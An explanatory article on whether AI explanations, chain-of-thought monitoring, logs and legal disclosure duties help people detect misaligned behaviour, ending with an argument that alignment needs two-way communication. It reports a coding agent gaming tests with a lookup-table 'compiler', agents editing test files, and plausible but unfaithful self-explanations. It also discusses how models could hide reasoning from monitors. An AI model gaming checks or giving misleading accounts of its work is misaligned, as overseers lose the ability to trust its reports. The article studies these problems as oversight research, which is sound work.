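# Explainability and communication requirements for AI alignment, and whether explanations help people detect misaligned behaviour

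## What explanation and transparency mean for an AI system's goals

AI alignment research tries to make systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Explainability research tries to tell people why a system gave a particular answer or took a particular action. A common proposal is to use explanations to check alignment. If a system gives its reasons or leaves a readable record of its work, people should be able to notice when it pursues something other than what they asked for. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that the European Union's AI Act already requires people to oversee high-risk systems, and overseers need something to examine. In *Dimensions of Explainability in AI Alignment*, Krutský, Němeček and colleagues (2025) argue that explainability should be the foundation of such oversight, because nobody can define and test every failure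 in advance. The proposal assumes that reviewers catch more bad behaviour with an explanation than without one.

### When a system serves the wrong goal

Developers do not write a modern AI system's goals into it directly. They choose something they can measure, such as ratings from human judges or the share of tests a program passes, and training favours whatever behaviour raises that measure. This often brings the system closer to what they wanted, but sometimes the system does well on the measure without serving its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. Reward hacking is one form of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that serves a goal other than the one the system's developers or users intended. "Goal" here means what the behaviour brings about, and does not imply that software has wishes.

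Coding agents, which use a language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text) to write, run and revise code with little human help, provide a clear example. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave such agents 30 programming tasks, each with a written specification and a set of visible tests. A second set, hidden from the agents, tested the same features in combination, as a real user would use them. One task was to build a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions a machine can run. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each input in the table and output the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

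Zhao and colleagues measure the problem as the difference between the two pass rates, Δ = s(visible) − s(hidden), which is 97 percentage points for the table. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, a gap of only 10 points. The search procedure chose among the versions using only the visible score, and it kept the table. Agents can also cheat by editing the test files, which is possible in the programming environment that Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built for *EvilGenie*.

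A system makes an honest mistake when it works towards the intended goal but falls short. In another *SpecBench* task, an agent built a database whose features each worked alone but failed in combination. It scored 100% on the visible tests and 35% on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues do not count this as a deliberate exploit, and they found such exploits rare compared with ordinary failures like this one. Experiments on human reviewers often use honest mistakes, which are easy to produce. But these are a weaker stand-in for misaligned behaviour, because nothing has shaped them to get past the reviewer.

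### What developers can disclose, and who reads it

Transparency, in its broad sense, is any disclosure that lets people see what a system is, how its developers made it, what it does or why. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) uses the word more narrowly, to mean inspection of a system's inner workings. The broad sense covers published documents as well as such inspection. An explanation is a statement, picture or record that someone offers to a person as the reason for an output or action. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computation to find out what it represents and why the model acts as it does. Many authors treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms, which makes it easy to mistake a readable account of a model for knowledge of its internal computation.

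Disclosures differ in how closely they relate to a particular action. The least specific are documents about a system as a whole, which describe its purpose, training and test results for regulators, firms that buy the system and outside auditors. Such a document might include a warning that an agent sometimes games tests, but the owner of one project could not learn from it that the compiler on her disk is a lookup table.

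A reason for a single output comes closer. Its reader is usually the user or a person affected by the decision, such as an applicant refused a bank loan. If someone had asked why the compiler produced these instructions for this program, the true answer would have been that the input matched a stored entry.

Language models can also write intermediate text, called the chain of thought, before an answer or action. Developers read it, sometimes using a second model to screen it. Monitorability is how well a reader or another model can predict the model's relevant behaviour from its chain of thought or its actions. The chain of thought would be highly monitorable in this respect if the agent wrote there that it planned to store the expected answers, but not if it wrote about parsing theory while filling the table.

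Agents also produce a trace, the record of plans, reasoning text, actions and results that a user or reviewer can see. In the compiler case, the trace would include the commands that ran the tests through the existing compiler. Such evidence is hard to fake, but reviewers can easily overlook it. Zhao and colleagues observe that agents now produce more code than any developer can review, so in practice the automated tests become the only check.

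The last of these is the model's internals, which include its parameters, set by training, and its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it computes. Few people outside the developer can read these, and outside auditors need the developer to give them access. Auditing tools that use the activations are called white-box tools, and those that use only inputs and outputs are called black-box tools.

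Someone with access to a disclosure is not necessarily the right person to judge it. Gaube and colleagues describe a division of labour in which an operator watches single outputs, a domain expert reviews borderline cases, developers analyse behaviour over time, and a compliance officer monitors what operators and developers tell each other. This division matters for misalignment because a wrong goal may show only as a pattern across many outputs. For example, a single loan refusal and the reason given for it may seem sensible to the applicant, while a developer who compares thousands of refusals can see that the system treats one group worse than another.

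Krutský and colleagues say that lay readers and auditors need different things from an explanation. They propose testing whether lay readers draw correct conclusions from it and whether it helps auditors check compliance or investigate a failure. They list faithfulness to the model as a separate requirement, and warn that simplifying an explanation for lay readers can make it less faithful.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

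An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the behaviour. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew the line between the two sharply and complained that researchers kept blurring it. (In work on AI "hallucinations" the word often has another sense, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes: there an output is faithful if it sticks to what the user supplied.)

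Suppose the coding agent had handed over its table with a note describing how the compiler breaks up the source code, works out its structure and generates instructions. A programmer would find the note plausible, because real compilers work that way. The note would be false of this one, but the programmer could not tell this from the wording. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who already knew how the model reasoned would not need one. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, worse than one that looks bad.

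Language models learn from human writing, so their explanations of themselves resemble those people give. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) calls these self-explanations plausible by default. Later training may widen the gap between how plausible they are and how faithful they are. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Raters see the text of an explanation but not the computation behind it, so a model that built a real compiler and a model that built a table would earn the same rating for the same note. If raters prefer the textbook description to a frank admission about stored answers, training makes the textbook description more likely from both models.

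This does no harm for the model with the real compiler, because the acceptable account happens to be true. The acceptable account differs from the true one only when the behaviour is bad, so the pressure towards an unfaithful explanation is strongest where a reviewer most needs a faithful one. This can happen without any intention to deceive. Critch and Krueger warn that a developer who optimises explanations to convince people of a foregone conclusion is in effect training the system to deceive them whenever it has made a mistake. How strong the pressure is in practice is an open question. Raters who check an account against the work, and mark down false ones, would counteract it.

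Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that nobody will ever find a strictly faithful explanation, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information. They ask for a graded standard under which a method can be faithful enough for some use. But an explanation's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether it helps people detect misaligned behaviour. A note could describe every file in the compiler project correctly and still be useless because it leaves out the table. Researchers also have to estimate faithfulness through proxies, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating those proxies as an open problem.

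An unfaithful explanation can also help a person catch mistakes, as long as it looks worse when the output is worse. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlights don't reflect the model's reasoning, but the user does better with them because silly-looking highlights are a sign of a wrong answer. If training has made all of a system's explanations look good, the user doesn't have this clue.

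### Counting what a reviewer catches

The test of whether explanations help is what reviewers accept and reject. The detection rate is the share of bad outputs or actions that the reviewer identifies as bad, and the false alarm rate is the share of good ones that the reviewer identifies as bad. Neither means much alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100% but also a false alarm rate of 100%.

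Research on how people use AI advice defines overreliance as accepting a system's output when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. Appropriate reliance is accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes both from trust, which is an attitude, and from agreement with the system, which rises if people accept everything. Under a stricter scheme in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a person overrelies only by starting with the right answer and abandoning it for the system's wrong one. That scheme requires an initial answer from the person, which a reviewer of 2,900 lines of someone else's code does not have. If the reviewer only accepts or rejects the code, the overreliance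 rate under the first definition is 100% minus the detection rate.

Overall accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, can move in the opposite direction from detection. In an invented case, a system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them bad, and a reviewer judges them first without explanations and then with reassuring ones.

| | Without explanations | With reassuring explanations |
|---|---|---|
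| Bad outputs rejected (of 50) | 20 | 10 |
| Good outputs rejected (of 950) | 95 | 38 |
| Right judgements (of 1,000) | 20 + 855 = 875 | 10 + 912 = 922 |
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 92.2% |
| Detection rate | 40% | 20% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 4% |

Accuracy rose by almost five points even though the reviewer caught half as many bad outputs. Good outputs outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1, so a small gain in accuracy on the good ones outweighs a large loss on the bad ones. A reviewer who accepted every output unread would be 95% accurate but catch no bad outputs. The share of rejections that were justified also rose, from 17% to 21%.

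Is the reviewer with explanations worse at telling good from bad, or only more reluctant to object? Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose to answer such questions with signal detection theory, which separates a person's sensitivity to errors from the amount of evidence the person wants before reporting one. With H for the detection rate and F for the false alarm rate, the formulas that Benk and Miller (2026) use in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* are

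d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) for sensitivity, and c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)] for the threshold,

where Z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. In the invented case d′ slips from 1.03 to 0.91 and c climbs from 0.77 to 1.30. The reviewer has become slightly worse at seeing the difference and much slower to reject.

The explanations spare 57 good outputs from rejection but let 10 more bad ones through, so they do net harm if missing a bad output is more than 5.7 times as harmful as rejecting a good one. The ratio may well be lower for typing errors in a draft, but it easily exceeds 5.7 when an agent conceals what it has done to a company's software.

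### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theoretical work can establish the conditions under which an explanation could help a careful reader, but experiments are needed to measure how often those conditions hold. In the most common design, people receive AI advice that is sometimes wrong, with or without explanations. The experimenters know which advice is wrong, so they can compute detection rates directly, though most of the errors do not come from misaligned goals. Goal-identification experiments are closer to alignment because participants must say which objective an agent was pursuing, and the experimenters know which one they trained it on. In other experiments, people look for faults in an agent's reasoning and traces, which is closer to the daily work of supervision.

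Measurements on models involve no human readers. They can indicate whether an explanation or a chain of thought is faithful, or how monitorable it is, and so whether there was anything for a reader to find, but not whether a reader would have found it. In audits with planted behaviour, developers deliberately train a fault into a model and human auditors look for it with white-box or black-box tools. The auditors' findings can then be compared with the known fault. A planted fault may, however, be easier or harder to find than one that arose by itself.

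Reports from deployed systems involve real stakes and real supervisors, but they record only the misbehaviour that somebody noticed, so the total amount is unknown.

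## What laws, developers and researchers ask AI systems to disclose

Most of the binding rules on disclosure come from the EU's AI Act, whose heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists some of these by use, such as screening job applicants or assessing whether someone can repay a loan. Others count as high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The duties fall on providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and on deployers, the firms and public bodies that use it. Other disclosure rules and recommendations come from American state laws, a voluntary EU code, developers' pledges and researchers' proposals. Nearly all of these measures specify what someone should disclose, but very few call for checking whether readers of the disclosure catch more bad behaviour.

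### Documentation and instructions for use

Every high-risk system must come with instructions for the deployer. Article 13 in the European Commission's online text lists what they must contain, including the system's intended purpose, its measured accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could endanger people's health, safety or rights, and human oversight arrangements. If the system has technical means of explaining its output, the instructions must describe them. The list does not require providers to build such means, but the article's opening paragraph requires a design "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately.

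A deployer can compare the system's behaviour with its stated purpose and accuracy. This works badly when the provider's own tests are misleading. For example, a provider who knew only how the lookup-table "compiler" did on its visible tests would have reported high accuracy in good faith.

Article 14 of the same text requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to monitor it with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", the closest the article comes to mentioning misaligned behaviour. That wording would cover a system that served the wrong goal in a visibly odd way, but an overseer would see no anomaly in a lookup table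 that returned the right answer to every test.

The article also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of it. It does not require anyone to test whether aware overseers reject more wrong outputs. The rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by features such as their faces, is more concrete. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, a check that doesn't depend on the system explaining itself. EU or national law may waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work.

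General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding agents, have separate duties under the act. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a way to meet them. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. Following it does not give a developer a legal presumption of compliance, because only formally adopted technical standards can do that, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models. Its signatories send a report on each of these models to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises them, including a specification of how the developer intends the model to behave. Outsiders need some record of what the developer intended to judge whether the model's behaviour is misaligned.

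In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied to developers of the largest models since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but the act does not require them to commission an audit. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Few laws refer to misaligned behaviour so directly, but developers can report such deception only after someone has noticed it, and the act does not specify how to detect it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes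 effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties.

### Reasons for individual decisions

Article 86 in the Commission's text gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The deployer owes the explanation, so a bank that refuses a loan based on a system's score must provide it even if the bank bought the system from another firm, though the applicant will probably never see the system's instructions. The right covers decisions based on the output of Annex III systems, except those used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

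BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, campaigned for this right. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the information must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. A loan applicant who learns that the bank relied on her income may discover that it had the wrong figure. But her one case is unlikely to show her that the system serves the wrong goal. If a system approved loans that people could not repay because its developers had rewarded it for the number of approvals, the borrowers would be happy with the decision and have no reason to ask for an explanation.

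Article 86 does not explicitly require the explanation to be faithful. A court might well read that requirement into "meaningful", but an explanation that is only plausible could seem meaningful too. EU data protection law, which Article 86 leaves in place, is stricter. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract after an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice held that the person had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, so a general description of how credit scores tend to work would not be enough.

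### When the European duties take effect

The EU has postponed much of this. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delays the rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The full text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

| Article | What it gives people | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Instructions and information for deployers | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems; 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products |
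| 14 | Effective human oversight | The same dates as Article 13 |
| 86 | Reasons for the person affected | 2 August 2026 on its face, but with doubtful effect before December 2027 |

Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the Commission may also limit Articles 13 and 14, and neighbouring articles, for some products if the law for their sector already protects people at least as well.

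It is unclear when the right in Article 86 takes effect. The article is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone, so the act's general starting date, 2 August 2026, applies to it. But the right concerns decisions made with high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A borrower who was refused a loan could argue that Annex III already lists credit scoring by name, and the bank could reply that no system is legally high-risk yet. The amending regulation does not settle the matter. Even if the borrower won, the bank might have little to tell her, because the provider does not yet have to give the bank the information that Article 13 requires.

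The amended act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A provider can keep selling new units of an exempt model as long as the design stays the same. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the act, said in Soares (2026), *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, that a hiring system put on the market before December 2027, for example, may stay outside the rules indefinitely. The exemption refers to the whole regulation, not only the postponed chapter, so on a literal reading it would also remove the right to an explanation.

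The amendment also weakens employers' duty to prepare the people who read these disclosures. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to support staff in developing that knowledge, but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

### Readable chains of thought

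None of the rules described so far requires models to reason in readable text. The EU code comes closest, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that it lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning among the measures a developer might take when a model's risks are unacceptable. The list also includes filtering the training data and releasing the model in stages, so a signatory can choose another measure instead.

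*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, gives two reasons why the chain of thought may reveal what a model is about to do. First, a language model of the usual design has only a fixed number of steps of computation for each piece of text it produces, so on hard tasks it has to carry out long reasoning through the text, which serves as its working memory. Second, a model tends to write its reasoning down even on easier tasks, where it could do without the text. This second reason is a weaker basis for monitoring, since further training could remove the tendency.

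Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor models' written reasoning fragile because ordinary engineering decisions could remove it. Training that rewards only final results may let the reasoning drift away from normal language, and training that rewards reasoning for looking good may lead models to hide what a monitor needs to see. Some newer designs do part of their reasoning in activations, without writing that part down. The paper recommends that developers build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results when they release a model, and use them in decisions about training and deployment. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if a later one had become harder to monitor. The paper presents these measures as an addition to other safeguards, since some misbehaviour will get past any monitor of this kind.

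OpenAI describes a practice that addresses one of these dangers. In a September 2026 text on safety cases for training (structured arguments, with evidence, that it is safe to go ahead), the company says that the automated graders that score a model's work during training do not see its chain of thought, so they cannot reward the reasoning for sounding acceptable. Some pressure can still reach the reasoning, because the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, and training that changes one can change the other. The practice also does nothing to put useful information into the chain of thought, so each model has to be tested to find out whether that information is there.

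### Agents' traces and logs

An agent's actions leave evidence even if its reasoning is uninformative. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Under Article 13, providers must describe any built-in way to collect, store and interpret the logs. These duties have the same postponed dates. They cover events that help people identify risks and follow the system's operation, so the logs may contain much less than a full trace. For example, a log of only the compiler project's start, end and test score would have left out the commands that copied the answers.

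*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), makes the non-binding recommendation that users be able to see an agent's reasoning and a record of its actions, partly so that they can tell when it is pursuing the wrong goal. It also suggests that a second AI system monitor the agent, because the agent may take far more actions than a person can follow. However, it warns that the agent's written reasoning may not accurately reflect how it chose its actions.

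How useful the records are also depends on whether the reader knows what to look for. A programmer who saw the agent run an existing compiler might reasonably assume it was checking its own work against a trusted compiler. To see otherwise, she would have to connect that command with the table that appeared later.

### Model internals and access for outside evaluators

An inspector could in principle examine a model's computation directly instead of relying on what the model writes. The amended AI Act might allow the AI Office to do this for some systems, chiefly those built by the same company as their underlying general-purpose model and those that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the office may order companies "to provide access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". This wording is broad enough to include a model's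 internals but does not mention them. Companies that supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risk a fine, but their staff may not know why the model behaves as it does.

The code of practice is more specific. It asks signatories to give evaluation teams adequate access to a model, including its activations where appropriate. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set the more ambitious goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Few of these documents set a goal for detection, and this one is a research target rather than a condition for release.

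The code's safety chapter also requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, judged partly by comparable benchmark scores, or that it could not find a qualified evaluator. The first exemption could let a misaligned model avoid external testing, because benchmark scores may not reveal the misalignment. For example, the lookup table and a real compiler could have comparable scores on the visible tests.

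After release, signatories must also give outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions of their models and to the chains of thought, where these exist. Evaluators often get much less access than this, and those who can only send questions and read answers cannot compare an answer with the reasoning behind it. The Commission has had its own powers since 2 August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it can request information, demand access to general-purpose models and order recalls.

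In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embedded third-party evaluators, a step beyond occasional testing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would do the same. Both pledges followed disclosures that the companies' agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. An evaluator present during training could in principle notice a bad tendency before the model learns to produce presentable answers. How much the evaluators catch will depend on what they are allowed to see, how long they stay and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. The pledges are voluntary, and a company can withdraw them.

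### Questions and assumptions addressed to the user

In all the disclosures above, the system or its developer informs a reader. An agent can also ask the user what she meant, or state an assumption so that she can correct it. If the coding agent had written "I am assuming that only the visible tests matter", its user could have objected before it wrote any of the table. Shavit and colleagues suggest that agents ask for clarification when they are uncertain about a user's goal. This idea is more central to arguments for two-way communication.

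The law requires much less. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing directly with one, according to the European Commission's summary. This protects users from mistaking a machine for a person, but it doesn't show them whether the system has understood them. Having an agent ask users questions also has a limit, because the agent can only ask about uncertainties it detects, and a system trained towards the wrong measure may detect none.

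### Requirements that an explanation exist, and requirements that it work

The table sets the forms of disclosure side by side. Its last column records whether anyone must test that the disclosure does its job.

| What people get to see | Who asks for it | Does it bind? | What it should help them detect | Is there a duty to test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use | Article 13 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Departures from the stated purpose or accuracy | No test of what readers detect |
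| Information and tools for overseers | Article 14 | Yes, from the same dates | Anomalies and unexpected performance | Oversight must be effective, but the article sets no test |
| Reports on a model | The EU code; California's SB 53 | The code is voluntary; SB 53 binds | Severe risks; under the code, also departures from intended behaviour | Only of safety measures, under the code |
| Reasons for a decision | Article 86 | Yes, but with doubtful effect before December 2027 | Errors in one person's case | No |
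| Chain of thought | Korbak and colleagues; the EU code as an option | No | Plans to cheat, deceive or cause harm | Korbak and colleagues recommend tests of monitorability |
| Traces and logs | Articles 12 and 13; Shavit and colleagues | The articles will; the paper does not | Risky events; actions that serve a wrong goal | No test of what readers detect |
| Internals | The EU code; possibly the AI Office | The code does not; an order would | Causes that outputs do not reveal | No |
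| Access for outsiders | The EU code; Anthropic and OpenAI | No | Problems the developer missed or played down | Evaluators must be qualified, under the code |
| Questions and assumptions | Shavit and colleagues | No | Misunderstood instructions | No |

Article 14 comes closest to legally requiring that oversight work in practice, because a person who is given an explanation and still misses the bad outputs is hardly overseeing the system effectively. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how an authority could check this. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that the screen shows an explanation, that the stop button works and that the overseer attended a course, but the overseer could still miss every bad output. Testing real overseers at work would check whether they catch bad outputs, but it costs more than using a checklist,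 and a result from one hospital or bank may not hold in another.

A test of the second kind could mix known bad outputs with good ones and measure detection and false alarm rates with and without the explanation. Articles 13, 14 and 86 do not require such a test. Technical standards might eventually supply a method, but they are late. The European Parliament reports that by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on how providers manage quality, and the others were still in development.

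The code of practice asks signatories to test whether their safety measures work as planned and whether people, or the model itself, could get around them. A developer would therefore need some evidence that monitoring its model's reasoning works if it relied on that reasoning being readable to keep a serious risk acceptable, but not if it published the reasoning for other purposes.

Articles 13, 14 and 86 cite no evidence that their measures improve detection, which is normal for legislation. Korbak and colleagues do cite evidence, including models that wrote down their intention to exploit a flaw in the scoring. They also cite *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), in which a monitor caught more cheating on coding tasks when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs. That monitor was a language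 model, whereas the human overseers Article 14 describes read more slowly, get tired, and may find a well-written excuse more persuasive.

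## Why alignment may need communication in both directions

An explanation carries a limited amount of information from a system to a person, and even a perfectly faithful one tells the system nothing about what the person wants. With the lookup-table "compiler", information was missing on both sides. The user did not know about the stored answers, and the visible test score did not reflect her need for a compiler that worked on new programs. Some researchers conclude that people and systems have to exchange information about goals, and one philosopher argues that alignment is impossible without language.

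### LaCroix's argument from missing information

Travis LaCroix set out the argument most fully in a draft, *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022), and revised it in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2024). He claims that linguistic communication is necessary for "robust" alignment, in which the objectives of person and system match as closely as the stakes require. He uses "language" to mean the capacity behind English or any other natural language. Its key feature is compositionality, which means that the meaning of a sentence depends on its parts and how they combine. A limited vocabulary can therefore express an unlimited number of messages.

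The argument borrows from economics, where a principal-agent problem can arise whenever one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent). A car owner, for example, often can't tell whether the repairs a mechanic recommends are necessary. In the 2022 draft the argument has seven steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Principal-agent problems are mainly problems of unequal information.
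2. Alignment problems have the same structure as principal-agent problems.
3. So alignment problems are mainly problems of unequal information.
4. Solving a problem of unequal information takes some means of transferring information, and a more complex problem takes a more powerful means.
5. So complex alignment problems take a powerful means of transferring information.
6. Language is a uniquely powerful means of transferring information.
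7. So robust alignment on complex matters requires language.

Step 1 is surprising because a conflict of interest seems the more obvious cause. LaCroix defends it by going through the possible combinations of values and information. If the parties share both, nothing goes wrong. If their values conflict but the principal knows everything the agent knows, the principal can write a contract under which the agent does exactly what the principal would have done, a result LaCroix takes from the economists Laffont and Martimort. For example, a car owner who knew as much as the mechanic would pay only for necessary work.

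But delegation can fail even when the principal and agent want the same thing, if information is missing. Suppose the principal picks a number and both win a prize if the agent guesses it. The agent will probably guess wrong unless the principal can tell it the number. LaCroix concludes that a conflict of values is neither sufficient nor necessary for a principal-agent problem.

In step 2, he replaces the human agent with an AI system and the agent's interests with the measure that training optimises. The compiler fits this pattern well. Economists would call the table a hidden action, something the agent does that the principal cannot observe.

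### From useful to necessary

The contract in step 1 works on agents who respond to pay and penalties. A developer who knew everything about a misaligned model would still need a way to change it, and knowing about the lookup table does not produce a compiler. LaCroix admits that the economic model is idealised. His 2024 definition of the alignment problem lists both misaligned objectives and unequal information as sources of the problem, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that misaligned objectives cannot cause it by themselves.

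He calls step 6 perhaps the most contentious, and the conclusion depends on what "uniquely powerful" means. It could mean that language conveys more than any other channel, or that no other channel conveys enough. Step 7 follows only from the second meaning, because a channel that conveys less than language might still convey enough.

Most of LaCroix's evidence shows that language is better than the alternatives. He points out that parents use it to teach children subtle norms, and that language and cooperation probably developed together in human evolution. He also considers inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches what people do and infers the goal that would explain it. If this worked well enough, a system could learn goals without conversation. LaCroix objects that many different goals can explain the same behaviour, that the method wrongly assumes people act optimally,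 and that asking people what they want is much faster than watching them.

These are good reasons to ask, but they don't show that watching must fail. Asking is faster, but that makes it necessary only when there is no time to observe. Words are ambiguous too. LaCroix compares the ambiguity of behaviour to the philosophical puzzle about following a rule, but Saul Kripke's well-known version of that puzzle is about language. In it, nothing people have said or done so far settles what they mean by "plus".

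To close the gap, the 2022 draft argues that any solution general and systematic enough for complex alignment would be linguistic. Even reading someone's goals directly from the brain would count as linguistic, it argues, if thought has the structure of a language. Defining language this broadly makes the claim harder to refute but less informative. A specification in formal notation would presumably count as language too, and few people doubt that a complex system needs some kind of specification.

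Both versions argue that language is necessary for alignment. The draft concedes that its arguments are not definitive and calls language highly effective "if not necessary". The 2024 paper keeps the wording of the main claim but adds that the arguments at least make it plausible that language is "highly valuable" for alignment. The arguments support this weaker claim much better, and it is enough to justify building systems that ask questions and accept corrections.

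LaCroix thinks language models have not yet met his condition, because in his view they produce the form of language without its meaning. But he allows that a merely functional grasp of language might be enough to solve some kinds of misalignment. By that standard, coding agents that carry out long written instructions go a good way towards meeting the condition. LaCroix also grants that language does not guarantee alignment, and these agents' failures illustrate this. For example, the agent that built the lookup table had a written specification for a C compiler.

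### Instructions based on mistaken expectations

A plain instruction can fail because people choose their words with some idea of what the system will do in response. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, give a formal account of this. They describe a situation as a list of facts, and each action as something that requires certain facts and makes others true or false. The person states a goal Gᴴ but wants a possibly larger set of facts, G\*. Let T(π, I, D) be the situation that results from carrying out plan π, where I is the starting situation and D describes the available actions. The letter R marks the robot's real circumstances, and H marks what the person believes about them. The stated goal is misaligned if there is some plan π for which

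T(π, Iᴿ, Dᴿ) ⊇ Gᴴ but T(π, Iᴿ, Dᴿ) ⊉ G\*.

In words, the robot could do everything the person said and still miss something she wanted.

In their example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. She believes the only tea leaves in the kitchen are the good ones, which take a ladder to reach. Every way of making tea that she can imagine uses those leaves, so "make tea" is a complete instruction given her beliefs. But there are also poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard, and the robot's shortest plan uses them because they are closer.

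She has also said that she expects the robot to fetch the ladder, climb up, take the good leaves and make the tea. The robot cannot climb ladders, so it cannot follow this plan, but it can still use the plan as evidence of what she wants. If the robot knows what she believes, it can work out what outcome she expects from the plan, and that outcome must include everything she wants.

| Fact in the situation she expects | Can the robot bring it about? | Does she want it? |
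|---|---|---|
| There is tea | Yes | Yes, and she said so |
| The tea is made from good leaves | Yes, by another route | Yes, but she didn't say so |
| The robot has used the ladder | No | No, it was only a means |

The robot could ask her, "Would you mind if I didn't use the ladder?" If she doesn't mind, the robot can look for a plan that delivers everything else she expects, including the good leaves, without asking about them. If she does, her answer shows that the robot cannot do what she wants. Asking "Is tea all you want?" instead would not help, because she would say yes without it having occurred to her that tea could come from other leaves.

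An explanation could also help her correct the instruction. If the robot said, "I'll use the leaves at the bottom of the cupboard because they are closest", she would learn that those leaves exist and ask for the others. The robot learns about her goal by asking the question, and she learns about the robot's situation from its explanation.

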